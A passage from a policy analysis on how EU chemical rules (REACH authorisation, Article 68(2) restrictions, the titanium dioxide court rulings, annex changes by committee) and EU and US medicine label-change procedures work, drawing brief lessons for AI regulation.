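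The Commission told the Ombudsman that authorisation had proved too burdensome, especially for widely used substances, and that it was now more cautious about adding substances to Annex XIV and increasingly preferred restrictions. Restrictions avoid hundreds of individual applications, but they return the burden of proof to the authorities. The Ombudsman objected that administrative convenience was no reason to avoid listing a substance, but the inquiry could not make the Commission add one.

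### Article 68(2): carcinogens in consumer products

Article 68(2) of REACH allows a faster kind of restriction based on a hazard finding. It covers substances that the EU classifies as CMRs in category 1A (known to cause the harm in humans) or 1B (presumed to cause it), when consumers could use them or products containing them. The Commission can restrict consumer use without a formal dossier or opinions from RAC and SEAC, but the member-state vote and the scrutiny by Parliament and the Council still apply.

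The process is close to automatic for chemicals sold on their own or in mixtures such as paints and glues. Whenever the EU adds a substance to one of these hazard categories, the Commission proposes adding it to a standing ban on sales to the general public. The European Commission's *Criteria and procedure for the implementation of Article 68(2) of REACH* (2014) justifies this by the potential for exposure, even if only theoretical.

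The Commission did not want to do the same for finished objects, because many of them hold a substance so tightly that nobody comes into contact with it. The paper's examples include chromium in steel and borates in glass. According to the paper, member-state officials had also found the first restriction of this kind, a 2013 measure on PAHs in rubber and plastic, difficult to discuss because the file was so technical.

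The paper therefore proposed a public consultation of at least three months and a report on exposure, alternatives, economic effects and enforceability. The Commission could also consult a scientific committee if necessary. Lawmakers had let the Commission skip most of the ordinary procedure, but it added back a shorter version. That was sensible, given how little anyone knew about which objects contained which chemicals, but it lost some of the time the shortcut was meant to save.

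The 2014 paper suggested starting with four product categories, including textiles. After a public consultation and a technical workshop in February 2017, the Commission adopted a restriction on 33 CMRs in clothing, other textiles and footwear in October 2018. It has applied since 1 November 2020. Adoption came almost four years after the paper and compliance six years after it, so the simplified route was no faster than the ordinary one had been for clay targets, but it covered 33 substances at once.

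Childcare articles were on the same list of four. The European Commission's *Restrictions* page, which includes decisions as recent as March 2026, describes the PAH and textile measures under this route but none for childcare articles, more than 11 years after the paper suggested them. (The failed proposal on disposable nappies was a separate file under the ordinary procedure.) Removing the expert committees shortens the procedure, but Article 68(2) still leaves the Commission free to decide whether and when to start it.

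### Titanium dioxide: a finding overturned in court

The categories used in Article 68(2) come from another EU law, the classification, labelling and packaging regulation (CLP). An authority proposes a classification, RAC gives an opinion, and the Commission can make the classification binding across the EU by adding it to an annex through a delegated act. Manufacturers must then label the substance accordingly, and other laws impose their own duties on substances in the same category.

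In 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed classifying titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, medicines and toys, as a category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 RAC supported the lower category 2, for suspected carcinogens. Of the two, only category 1B would have brought the pigment within the scope of Article 68(2). The Commission followed RAC in Regulation 2020/217, dated October 2019. The classification covered powders in which at least 1 per cent of the material consists of particles no wider than 10 micrometres.

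Manufacturers, importers and users of titanium dioxide sued, challenging RAC's interpretation of a study that had been decisive for the classification. If animals inhale more dust than their lungs can clear, the overload itself may cause tumours, which may then be poor evidence of the substance's effects at normal doses. RAC therefore had to estimate how much of the lungs' capacity the particles had filled.

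To calculate the volume of titanium dioxide in the lungs, RAC used the density of single particles. But the tiny particles in the study tend to clump together, and the clumps are less dense, so the same mass takes up more space than RAC's figure implied. The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) explains that the General Court held that RAC had ignored this clumping and that RAC's conclusion about an acceptable overload was implausible. The court also held that the Commission had made the same "manifest error" by relying on RAC.

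The General Court found a second error. CLP allows a carcinogen classification only for a substance with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The hazard here arose only from particles of a certain size and form, in quantities large enough to overload the lungs. The court decided that this was not a property of titanium dioxide itself.

France and the Commission appealed and lost on 1 August 2025. The reasoning in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) is narrower than the General Court's. Judges may check whether experts considered every relevant factor, but may not decide for themselves which density value is right, since that requires a scientific assessment. The General Court had overstepped this limit, but the annulment stood because RAC had not taken clumping into account when it assessed the study.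 The Court of Justice did not need to rule on the "intrinsic property" argument, so that question remains open for other dusts.

Under the Court of Justice's ruling, regulators can still give one study decisive weight, but they must show that they considered the facts that could undermine it. The courts did not find that titanium dioxide is safe. The requirement gives judges more influence over the science than the court's language suggests, because enforcing it involves deciding which facts are relevant. Deciding that clumping matters to a calculation of lung volume is a scientific judgement, though an easy one here.

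Unlike applicants under Annex XIV, the pigment companies did not benefit from the wait. European Coatings describes the 2025 ruling as removing the duty to classify and label the powders. Nine years after the French proposal, the EU had no valid classification, and regulators who still wanted one would have to reassess the evidence.

### Moving the dispute to the finding

The companies challenged the hazard finding because, once it was in place, arguments about the cost of warning labels or the need for a white pigment in paint had little legal force. Producers of coal tar pitch had already succeeded in the same way. Lexgo's *The Court of Justice dismisses the appeal brought by the Commission* reports that the General Court annulled the pitch's classification as toxic to aquatic life in 2015, again for a manifest error of assessment, and that the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2017.

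Two victories are too few to establish how often such challenges succeed, but they show companies what kind of argument can win. Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented member companies of the Titanium Dioxide Industry Association, called the ruling a landmark, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. Even so, a careful expert committee will now expect opponents to search its opinion for a factor it didn't examine, so it may take longer over future findings.

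Governments can also contest a trigger without a lawsuit, by withholding unanimity in the Member State Committee, and the Commission can do so by leaving a substance off Annex XIV or declining to use Article 68(2). Declining to act is harder to challenge, because there may be no published decision to annul. An AI law that attached fixed duties to a finding of dangerous capability could have the same weakness.

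A hazard trigger still has an advantage over the restriction procedure. It limits the argument to a question that scientists can often answer, and companies can't reargue the consequences every time. The Candidate List shows that such a trigger can work quickly when the consequences are mild. More serious consequences give opponents more reason to contest the finding and officials more reason to hesitate before making it.

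The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oppdatering av CLP-forordningen* (2026) describes a European Commission consultation, open until 24 November 2026, on transferring certain hazard findings into CLP's annex of binding classifications. The findings concern hormone disruptors and highly persistent chemicals that authorities have already identified under REACH or the EU's pesticide and biocide laws. The aim is "one substance, one assessment", which should spare regulators from proving the same hazard repeatedly. The first assessment would also become more important to win, because its result would carry over.

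## Rewriting REACH's data requirements by committee

Experts can only find a chemical hazardous if somebody has tested it. REACH gives most of that work to the companies that make or import the chemical, and Annexes VII to XI specify the data they must supply. The Commission can change these annexes if member-state officials agree. It used this power to bring nanomaterials properly under REACH, and since April 2026 it has planned to use the same power instead of reforming the law more widely.

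### Which tests a company must supply

The more of a chemical a company makes or imports, the more data it must submit. Article 12 of REACH sets four thresholds, measured in tonnes per company per year.

| Annex | Applies from | Examples of what the tests look for |
|---|---|---|
| VII | 1 tonne | Gene mutations in bacteria; poisoning from a single dose |
| VIII | 10 tonnes | Harm from repeated doses over 28 days; first signs of harm to reproduction |
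| IX | 100 tonnes | Harm from repeated doses over 90 days; harm to the developing foetus |
| X | 1,000 tonnes | Harm to fertility and offspring in a larger study; in some cases, cancer |

The steps are cumulative, so a company that imports 200 tonnes must satisfy Annexes VII, VIII and IX. Before running a new test under Annex IX or X, a company must send ECHA a proposal. Annex XI lets companies skip a standard test if they can justify doing so. For instance, they may use results from a closely related chemical ("read-across") or combine several incomplete sources that support the same conclusion ("weight of evidence").

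*Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship* (Kostić and Koekkoek, 2025), by two Dutch members of parliament, describes a letter in which their committee told the Commission that the data required under REACH were insufficient to identify certain hazards.

Article 131 of REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006) provides the power to fill such gaps. Its single sentence allows amendments to the annexes under the regulatory procedure with scrutiny. It sets no deadline, doesn't specify what evidence a change needs, and doesn't require changes to make the rules stricter.

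### How nanomaterials got into the annexes

Nanomaterials consist of particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. At that size a substance can behave differently in the body from a coarser powder with the same chemical formula. The 2006 annexes had no requirements specific to nanomaterials, so a company could include them in a registration without showing that anyone had assessed their distinct risks.

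In October 2012 a European Commission review concluded that REACH was the best framework for managing nanomaterials but needed more specific requirements. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) added them by amending nine annexes. It defined a "nanoform" of a substance and made companies report the size, shape and surface properties of each one they register. They may group similar nanoforms, but must show that the differences within a group don't affect the safety assessment.

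The Commission also had to change the tests, because some of the standard ones don't work on particles this small. The usual gene mutation test exposes bacteria to the chemical, but some nanoforms can't get through a bacterium's cell wall, so a negative result may not show that they are harmless. In such cases companies must use mammalian cells or another recognised method. For the lowest tonnage, the single-dose toxicity test now gives the substance by inhalation instead of by mouth, unless people are unlikely to be exposed. And a company can no longer justify read-across between nanoforms on similar molecular structure alone.

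The European Commission (2017) had a draft by 9 October 2017, five years after the review. Member states approved the amendment on 26 April 2018, according to ECHA (2018), and the Council received the text on 8 May. The three-month veto period should therefore have ended in August, but the Commission did not adopt the regulation until 3 December. It applied from 1 January 2020, seven years and three months after the review.

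Most of the wait came before there was a draft to vote on, so the committee procedure explains little of it. Getting from the draft to adoption took 14 months, and companies then had 13 months to prepare. The regulation doesn't explain the earlier delay, but its contents suggest that some of it had scientific causes. Officials needed a workable definition of nanomaterials and replacements for unsuitable tests, and they could not yet use computer models that predict toxicity from chemical structure to identify which nanoforms deserved priority. But the Commission had recommended a definition in October 2011, a year before the review, so the missing science probably doesn't account for all five years.

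Changing the annexes didn't guarantee that companies would supply the data either. EEB and HEAL (2026), two groups that campaign for stricter chemical rules, wrote to the Commission in June 2026 and cited an ECHA report that found persistent gaps in the data on nanoforms. Companies had not updated 54 per cent of active registrations since 2021, and 16 per cent had gone a decade without an update.

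### From a new law to new annexes

The Commission promised a full revision of REACH in its 2020 Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability. The plans included registering polymers (the long-chain molecules in plastics), which are currently exempt, and requiring more data on low-volume chemicals. After several postponements, and with Europe's chemical industry in difficulty, the emphasis moved to simplification and competitiveness.

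Kostić and Koekkoek expected Parliament and the Council to negotiate changes to the law itself, while committees of officials dealt with the annexes. So before the reform collapsed, the Commission already intended to use comitology alongside legislation.

The legislative part failed first. On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the draft (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). In October the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers that there was no timeline for a new version (Agence Europe, *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*). On 27 April 2026 she told Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not propose a revision. It would instead improve enforcement and look for ways to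 simplify and modernise REACH through comitology.

Months later, on 1 September, Lorusso (2026) wrote in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that it was not yet clear which changes the Commission would take forward under that plan.

One candidate is the mixture assessment factor. REACH mostly assesses each chemical as if people were exposed to it alone, although everyone is exposed to many at once. The factor would lower the exposure allowed for each chemical to account for the others. For example, a chemical passes today if exposure to it is 40 per cent of the level considered safe, but with a factor of five, exposure would have to stay below 20 per cent of that level. A newer version would divide up an acceptable total risk according to how much each chemical contributes to it. In August 2026 the Commission's environment department publicised research in favour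 of the idea, which is a much earlier step than drafting an amendment.

The Commission has moved further on one restriction. Europalov's *REACH-forordningen* (2026) records a draft of 8 May 2026 to restrict CMRs in childcare articles, the product category the Commission first suggested in 2014. The draft would make REACH stricter through Annex XVII but would not change the data requirements.

### Certainty for companies and a smaller role for Parliament

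Roswall argued that reopening REACH would "not be helpful" when industry needs certainty and predictability (Ranger, *EU REACH regulation*, 2026). The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision. Cefic, the European industry's main association, argues in *A 10-Point Action Plan to Simplify REACH* (2025) that the law is sound and that most problems come from how authorities apply and enforce it. It wants the Commission to update annexes and guidance "without reopening the legal text", which would cut costs for an industry that has been closing plants since 2022.

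Companies have reason to fear a long negotiation in which any article of REACH might change, but an open-ended list of possible annex changes also creates uncertainty. The Commission has also left REACH partly open to legislators. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains a compromise text on ECHA's governance that amends REACH through the ordinary legislative procedure.

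Legislation isn't always much slower either. The Commission proposed a package simplifying chemical labelling and related rules in July 2025, and ministers approved it in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). That was 16 months, only two more than the nanomaterials amendment took from draft to adoption. But the package mostly reduced burdens on business, and a law requiring polymers to be registered would probably meet more resistance.

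Critics object that the committee route sidelines Parliament. In *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, Weizman (2026) called the plan a "power grab" and a potential win for the chemicals lobby. Parliament can veto an annex change agreed by the Commission and member states, so accounts that say it has no part in the procedure are wrong. But it can only do so on limited grounds, and it can't amend the text. Members therefore can't accept lighter paperwork in return for registering polymers, as they could have in a negotiation over a new law.

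The evidence suggests but does not prove that industry shaped the Commission's plans. Food Packaging Forum reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission's proposals for revising REACH regulation* (2025), the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) found seven of Cefic's ten proposals in ideas that the Commission presented to national officials in April 2025. Meetings show access rather than influence, and a count of matching proposals treats them all as equally important. Some are uncontroversial, such as better enforcement, which the EEB also wants. A firmer judgement about capture must wait until the Commission publishes its drafts.

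Industry's position has hardened. Cefic's earlier paper, *A 10 point plan for targeted and effective revision of REACH*, accepted a mixture factor for widely used, high-volume chemicals with long-term environmental hazards. Cefic's current plan opposes putting one into REACH. Kostić and Koekkoek also found Cefic much less willing to compromise on polymers, low-volume chemicals and mixtures than it had been a few years earlier.

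### Where the power stops

Article 131 lets the Commission amend only REACH's annexes. The exemption for polymers and the one-tonne threshold for registration are in the articles, so the Commission can't change them this way. This rules out some of what campaigners want. EEB's *Options for improved implementation, enforcement, and modernization of REACH* (2026) proposes using comitology to identify all carcinogens "irrespective of the volume", but the Commission can't use a new annex to require a registration file for a chemical that nobody has to register.

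It is less clear whether the committee procedure can be used to change the data requirements for chemicals between one and ten tonnes. The nanomaterials amendment did so when it changed Annex VII, which applies from one tonne. But an opponent could argue that a new law is needed, because Article 138 says that after a review the Commission "may present legislative proposals" to change these requirements, whereas it expressly mentions the committee procedure for certain reproductive toxicity tests in Annex VIII.

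Even within an annex, the Commission may change only "non-essential elements" of the law. That clearly allows it to replace a bacterial test with one on mammalian cells, but not to delete every test in Annex VII, which would leave companies registering chemicals with almost nothing to report about their hazards. In less clear cases, the EU's courts ask whether a change involves a political choice that belongs to the legislature. The Council, for example, used the same procedure to adopt rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders. Parliament challenged the rules, and in 2012 the Court of Justice annulled them because they involved such choices.

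The EEB goes further and argues that REACH gives the Commission no mandate to lower the level of protection, directly or indirectly. This is too strong if it means no requirement can be relaxed. REACH also aims to support competitiveness and reduce animal testing, and dropping a redundant test serves both aims without making anyone less safe. The argument is much more convincing against a change that would leave serious hazards undetected, because annex amendments must respect the law's aims.

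Parliament, the Council or any member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul an amendment without showing that it affects them. Others usually have to show that it directly concerns them, which is easier for a company that must run a new test than for people who might be exposed to an untested chemical.

In 2016 the Commission used the same committee procedure to add on-road emission tests for cars, but at first it allowed cars in those tests to emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to relax a limit set by the legislature. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the measure did not directly concern the cities, so they could not challenge it. It therefore never decided whether the relaxation was lawful. Environmental groups have had a somewhat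 better route to court since 2021, because they can ask the Commission to review such a measure and then challenge its answer.

### Loosening through the annexes

Campaigners and industry want to use the same power for opposite purposes. The EEB wants the annexes to require more data on hormone disruptors and carcinogens. EEB's *Debunking CEFIC's "Simplification" Agenda* (2026) describes a leaked list of Cefic's requests, which include more freedom to skip two Annex IX tests (the 90-day toxicity study and the prenatal development study). Cefic also wants weight-of-evidence arguments to count for more under Annex XI.

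The EEB is hostile to this list, but Cefic's public plan supports much of the EEB's account. In the plan, Cefic complains that waiving tests under Annex XI is "almost impossible" and asks for more flexibility. It also wants regulators to have to justify rejecting a company's alternative to an animal test. That would shift part of the burden of proof onto ECHA, which would have to explain, without the test result that might settle the matter, why the company's argument was inadequate.

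There are good reasons to replace some animal tests. The European Commission (2016) amended Annexes VII and VIII to make laboratory methods without live animals the normal way to test for skin and eye irritation. If a new method detects the same harm, companies save money and spare animals without reducing safety. The disagreement is over whether such methods exist for more complicated harms, such as damage to a foetus. The EEB says that most are not yet developed and validated for every health effect. It also cites ECHA's finding that many existing waivers lacked an adequate scientific justification, which is a strong reason to improve waivers before making them easier to get.

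Weakening a data requirement is harder to notice than lifting a ban. If a company doesn't run a test, nobody learns what it would have shown, and the chemical may never reach the Candidate List or be restricted. If authorities later suspect a problem, they have to prove an unacceptable risk with less evidence. A change to Annex IX could therefore make restrictions harder to adopt even if the legal standard in Article 68 stayed the same.

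Cefic's list also covers Annex XV, which sets out what a proposed restriction must contain. Cefic would require each proposal to include "clear substance identifiers", an overview of the targeted uses, and a cost-benefit assessment of other ways to manage the risk. The EEB expects the identifier requirement to obstruct restrictions on whole groups of chemicals. Whether it would depends on the wording, since an identifier could describe a group. But if authorities had to identify each chemical separately, they could hardly have proposed the universal PFAS restriction.

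## Changing the warnings on medicines already on sale: the EU and the United States

If nobody tests a chemical for a particular harm, regulators may never learn about it. Medicines regulators can still learn about harms that testing missed, because doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects for as long as a medicine is on sale. When the reports point to a new risk, regulators can change the label, which is the approved information on how to use the medicine and what its risks are.

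They need that second chance because clinical trials are too small to catch rare harms. If a medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of finding no cases. *Comprehensive evaluation of post-approval regulatory actions during the drug lifecycle* (2021) followed 40 new medicines that the EU approved in 2009 and 2010. By July 2020, their labels had gone through 361 updates with new information about benefits or risks. Of these updates, 76 per cent added negative information, usually about side effects.

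### From a suspicion to a new warning

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the EU system together with national authorities, and it works as a loop:

1. **Report.** A doctor or patient reports a suspected side effect to the company or a national authority. Companies must send serious cases to EudraVigilance, the EU's database, within 15 days and other cases within 90.
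2. **Detection.** EMA and the national authorities search the database and the scientific literature for combinations of medicine and harm that look unusual.
3. **Validation.** Whoever found the potential signal checks that the evidence justifies further analysis and that the label doesn't already cover the problem.
4. **Confirmation.** An assessor from the country leading on that medicine decides whether to send the signal to EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC).
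5. **Assessment.** PRAC examines the evidence. If it wants more data, companies usually get two months to reply, and PRAC then takes 60 days to assess the answers.
6. **Label change.** PRAC publishes the new wording, and companies typically have two or three months to file it. Reports keep arriving under the new label, and the loop starts again.

Detection relies partly on comparing reports about different medicines. If liver failure appears in 2 per cent of reports about one medicine but in 0.5 per cent of reports about all the others, the odds are about four times as high, which warrants a closer look. This ratio doesn't measure a patient's risk of harm, because the database has no count of people who took the medicine without trouble. Reports of AI incidents have the same gap. The ratio can also rise just because publicity has prompted more people to report.

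This process can start, and PRAC can change the label, without proof that the medicine caused the harm. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines a signal as information suggesting a new causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". Each step requires stronger evidence. A report requires only a suspicion. To validate a signal, assessors consider whether the harm followed the dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine, and whether a biological explanation is plausible. PRAC can add a warning to the label when a causal link is a reasonable possibility. Restricting who may take the medicine usually requires a fuller review of its benefits and risks.

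Very few cases can be enough to justify a new warning. In 2017 EMA staff found seven well-documented reports of a rare brain infection in patients taking cladribine, a cancer drug. Doctors had reliably confirmed the diagnosis in five of them. PRAC agreed a new warning within six months. An authority would have little chance of restricting a chemical under REACH on the basis of seven case reports.

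Medicines regulators also hold much of the evidence themselves. EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports in 2025, including follow-ups on earlier cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies filed 96.9 per cent of their serious reports on time, compared with 86 per cent for national authorities. A company that wanted to delay a warning would have to argue about data that the regulator can already search.

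Companies have been much less useful at flagging possible risks. In February 2018 the EU began a pilot in which the makers of selected medicines had to search EudraVigilance and notify regulators of any signals. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 separate notifications, only one of which led to a PRAC assessment, and the EU has now ended the scheme. This is a good reason not to build a system around manufacturers' own alerts. It doesn't show that companies were hiding problems, because the pilot covered a limited list of substances and a company that finds a risk can apply directly to change its label.

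New wording recommended by PRAC normally applies to every product containing the substance, including generics, so one change can bind many companies.

### Thirty days or five months

*Improving the Safety of Medicines in the European Union* (Potts, Genov and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the system's performance and covers PRAC's first six years. The table follows potential signals through the process. Its last figure comes from *Medicine product information changed 228 times* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2019).

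| Stage | Number, 2012–2018 | What a case needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Potential signals reviewed | over 26,000 | An unusual pattern, a published case or an alert from elsewhere |
| Validated | 563 | Enough evidence of something new to justify more analysis |
| Confirmed | 465 | Agreement that PRAC should look at it |
| Assessed by PRAC | 453 | A place on the committee's agenda |
| Label change recommended | 228 | Usually a reasonable possibility of a causal link |

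PRAC asked only for routine monitoring in response to about a third of the signals it assessed. The figures for 2025 look similar. PRAC assessed 60 signals and recommended label changes for 26 of them (43 per cent), but 21 assessments were still open at the end of the year, so the final share may be higher.

The reported time for this depends on when the measurement starts and stops. *A description of signals during the first 18 months of the EMA* (2014), by Pacurariu, Coloma and colleagues, counted 125 signals up to December 2013 and found a median of 30 days to a decision, with a mean of 75. Potts and colleagues reported a median of about five months, measured from when an assessor confirms the signal to when PRAC adopts a recommendation. The difference doesn't seem to mean that PRAC became five times slower between the two studies.

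The 30-day median was probably measured from a later starting point, PRAC's first discussion. In that study, PRAC made 43 per cent of its decisions at the first meeting, and the shortest time was zero days. PRAC meets roughly once a month, so if those 43 per cent of cases were counted as zero days, the median case would be decided at the next meeting, about 30 days later. The study also covered only 18 months, so it could not include a case that took two years.

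Five months is the better figure for comparison with other systems, and it fits the official timetable of two months for the company's data and 60 days for the assessment. But it excludes the time between the first suspicious report and confirmation, and everything after the recommendation. PRAC publishes its recommendations within a month, and companies then have two or three months to file. A typical label change therefore takes perhaps eight or nine months from confirmation, and longer for the new leaflet to be in every box. This is still several times faster than the 45 months the EU took to restrict PAHs in clay targets.

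Potts and colleagues, who included EMA staff and the first two people to chair PRAC, had a stake in the system they praised. Their counts are easier to trust than their praise, because PRAC publishes its agendas, minutes and recommendations.

Their fastest case took five days. In May 2018, early results from Botswana suggested that dolutegravir, an HIV drug, might cause defects of the brain and spine in babies whose mothers were taking it when they conceived. PRAC advised women planning a pregnancy not to use it. The early results were based on four affected babies among 426 births, a rate of 0.94 per cent. As the researchers followed more births, the rate fell, and by 2022 it was about 0.11 per cent, similar to the rate for other women. The World Health Organization had already recommended the drug for women of childbearing age in 2019.

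PRAC's advice was reasonable given what it knew, since the possible harm was severe and other drugs existed. But some women would have avoided one of the best treatments available because of it. A low evidence threshold for warnings will produce some false alarms, which are acceptable only if somebody keeps collecting data and regulators are willing to relax a warning that turns out to be wrong.

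### The AstraZeneca vaccine, day by day

Several months is too long to wait if a medicine may be killing people, so the EU has faster tools. One is the urgent safety restriction, a change to the product information that a company or the Commission can trigger. According to *New Questions and Answers about the Centralised Procedure*, for a medicine with an EU-wide authorisation, EMA assesses the request within 24 hours, the company introduces the new wording, and the formal application follows within 15 days.

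Article 107i of the EU's medicines directive provides for a broader emergency review. According to EMA's *Questions and answers* on the procedure, a member state or the Commission must start one if safety data lead it to consider suspending a medicine, revoking its authorisation or banning its supply. It must also start one if a company decides to withdraw a product for safety reasons, but companies can't start the procedure themselves. Companies and the public get at most 20 days to send in data. *Title IX Pharmacovigilance*, the relevant part of the directive, then gives PRAC 60 days to make a recommendation. A member state that can't wait may suspend the medicine on its own territory immediately, as long as it informs the other member states by the next working day.

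If the problem affects only medicines that the EU authorised centrally, the Commission uses Article 20 of a separate regulation instead. According to EMA's *Questions and answers* on that route, PRAC has 30 days of active assessment, not counting the time the company takes to prepare its answers, which is generally up to a month.

AstraZeneca's covid-19 vaccine had a central authorisation, so Article 107i did not fit. EMA didn't open an Article 20 review in March 2021 either. It used the ordinary signal procedure on an accelerated timetable, as it explained in a statement that the Cyprus Press and Information Office (2021) republished. EMA's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events* (2021) records what happened:

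- **7 March:** Austria suspended one batch after reports of blood clots.
- **8 March:** An analysis found no overall increase in clots among vaccinated people.
- **11 March:** Denmark paused its use of the vaccine. A search of EudraVigilance found 269 cases of clotting, 45 of them fatal, and Belgium validated the signal.
- **12 March:** Belgium confirmed it.
- **13 March:** Norway alerted other regulators to three health workers, aged 30 to 49, who had clots in the veins that drain the brain and apparently low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.
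- **15 March:** Germany's vaccine regulator described seven people with clots and low platelets, and reported more clots in the brain's veins than chance would explain.
- **18 March:** PRAC recommended a warning by 31 votes out of 32 and told AstraZeneca to apply for the change by the next day.
- **29 March:** Outside experts met to discuss how the vaccine might cause the clots.
- **7 April:** PRAC adopted a second recommendation, and EMA announced that the label should list these clots as a very rare side effect.

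The first warning came six days after confirmation and eleven days after Austria's suspension. By then EMA had reviewed 18 cases of clots in the brain's veins and seven of clotting in multiple blood vessels, among around 20 million vaccinated people. A causal link was "not proven, but is possible", according to the statement republished by the Cyprus Press and Information Office.

The reassuring analysis of 8 March looked at clots too broadly. Ordinary clots are common, especially in older people, and later analyses still found fewer of them overall than expected. The danger was a rare combination of clots and low platelets, which mostly appeared in people under 60. Individual doctors and national regulators noticed this combination, and the assessment then focused on it. By 22 March EudraVigilance contained 34 cases of clots in the brain's veins within 14 days of vaccination in the countries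 EMA analysed, nearly eight times the expected number. EMA acknowledged that some of the excess may have come from increased reporting after the publicity.

National experts disagreed about how much to change the label. In April, one country argued that it was too early to list the clots as a side effect because nobody had shown how the vaccine would cause them. It said a clear warning was enough in the meantime. Another country wanted to amend the section on who should receive the vaccine. The Belgian assessor rejected this because PRAC had not formally weighed the benefits and risks for different groups.

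The label changed quickly, but governments still had to make the hardest decision, which was who should get the vaccine. France limited it to people over 55 and Germany to those over 60, while Denmark soon stopped using it. Letting countries decide differently was defensible, because the benefit of vaccination depended on how much covid-19 was circulating and which other vaccines a country had. It also shows that agreeing on a warning is much easier than agreeing on a restriction.

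### Vioxx and the power to order a new label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also collects reports of side effects, and companies must send it serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. Until 2007, it could not order a company to change a label. It could negotiate or threaten drastic measures, such as withdrawing the medicine's approval, but few officials wanted to use those measures in a dispute about wording.

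The weakness of that position became obvious with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The results arrived in March 2000 and appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4 per cent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen.

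Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, so Vioxx looked worse by comparison. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001 and wanted doctors to know about them. The label changed 14 months later, in April 2002, after long negotiations over the wording. It put the heart data under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings". Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

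An FDA official, Sandra Kweder, told the Senate in 2005 that the agency had to negotiate label wording with companies and would find the power to require changes useful. Congress granted it in 2007. Section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act works like this:

1. The FDA notifies the company of new safety information that it thinks belongs on the label.
2. The company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed.
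3. If the FDA disagrees with the answer, the two sides have up to 30 days for discussions, unless the FDA extends them.
4. Within 15 days of the end of the discussions, the FDA may order a change.
5. The company has 15 days to file the new label, or five days to appeal.

Without an extension or an appeal, a company can delay a label change for at most 90 days. The FDA can shorten the deadlines if public health requires it, and a company that defies an order faces fines. If the law had existed in 2001 and the FDA had acted straight after its advisers met, the Vioxx label could have changed by about May 2001, 11 months earlier than it did. The law wouldn't have shortened the 11 months between the trial results and the advisers' meeting, because the first deadline starts only once the FDA has decided that the label should change, and the section of the law doesn't limit how long that decision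 may take.

A recent case suggests that the deadlines work. On 17 April 2025 the FDA notified the makers of the two mRNA covid-19 vaccines that it wanted more detail in their existing warnings about heart inflammation. It approved the new labels on 25 June, 69 days later.

The FDA's evidence threshold resembles Europe's. Its regulations require a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", even if nobody has definitely established the link. Dhodapkar and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2022) examined 603 potential signals that the FDA had published from its reporting database between 2008 and 2019. Of those the agency had resolved, nearly four in five led to regulatory action, almost always a label change. For a sample from 2014 and 2015, however, published studies supported the FDA's decision in only about 30 per cent of cases. The agency may have had good unpublished evidence,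 but it evidently acts without waiting for published studies to support its decisions.

### Letting companies warn first

Under an American rule known as "changes being effected", a company with new evidence of a risk can also add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its application. The agency reviews the change afterwards and can reject it. A company still needs approval before it can weaken a warning.

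It is sensible that the US lets companies add warnings on their own authority but not delete them. An unnecessary warning does some harm, as dolutegravir showed, but the FDA can reverse it, and a company has little reason to put customers off its own product needlessly. It would be much more tempted to delete a warning that patients needed. The closest EU equivalent is the urgent safety restriction, but the company must wait for EMA's 24-hour assessment.

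The rule also gives companies a legal reason to act, because a company that doesn't strengthen a warning despite evidence of harm may have to pay damages. The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) was a musician who lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. Wyeth argued that she couldn't sue over its warnings because the FDA had approved them. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Wyeth could have strengthened the label without waiting for permission.

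Generic manufacturers are an exception because they must copy the original product's label. The Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients therefore couldn't sue them for failing to strengthen it. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies update their warnings, but it withdrew the plan in 2018. Most American prescriptions are for generics, so the company with the strongest incentive to update a label often no longer sells much of the drug.

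### Whether doctors follow the new label

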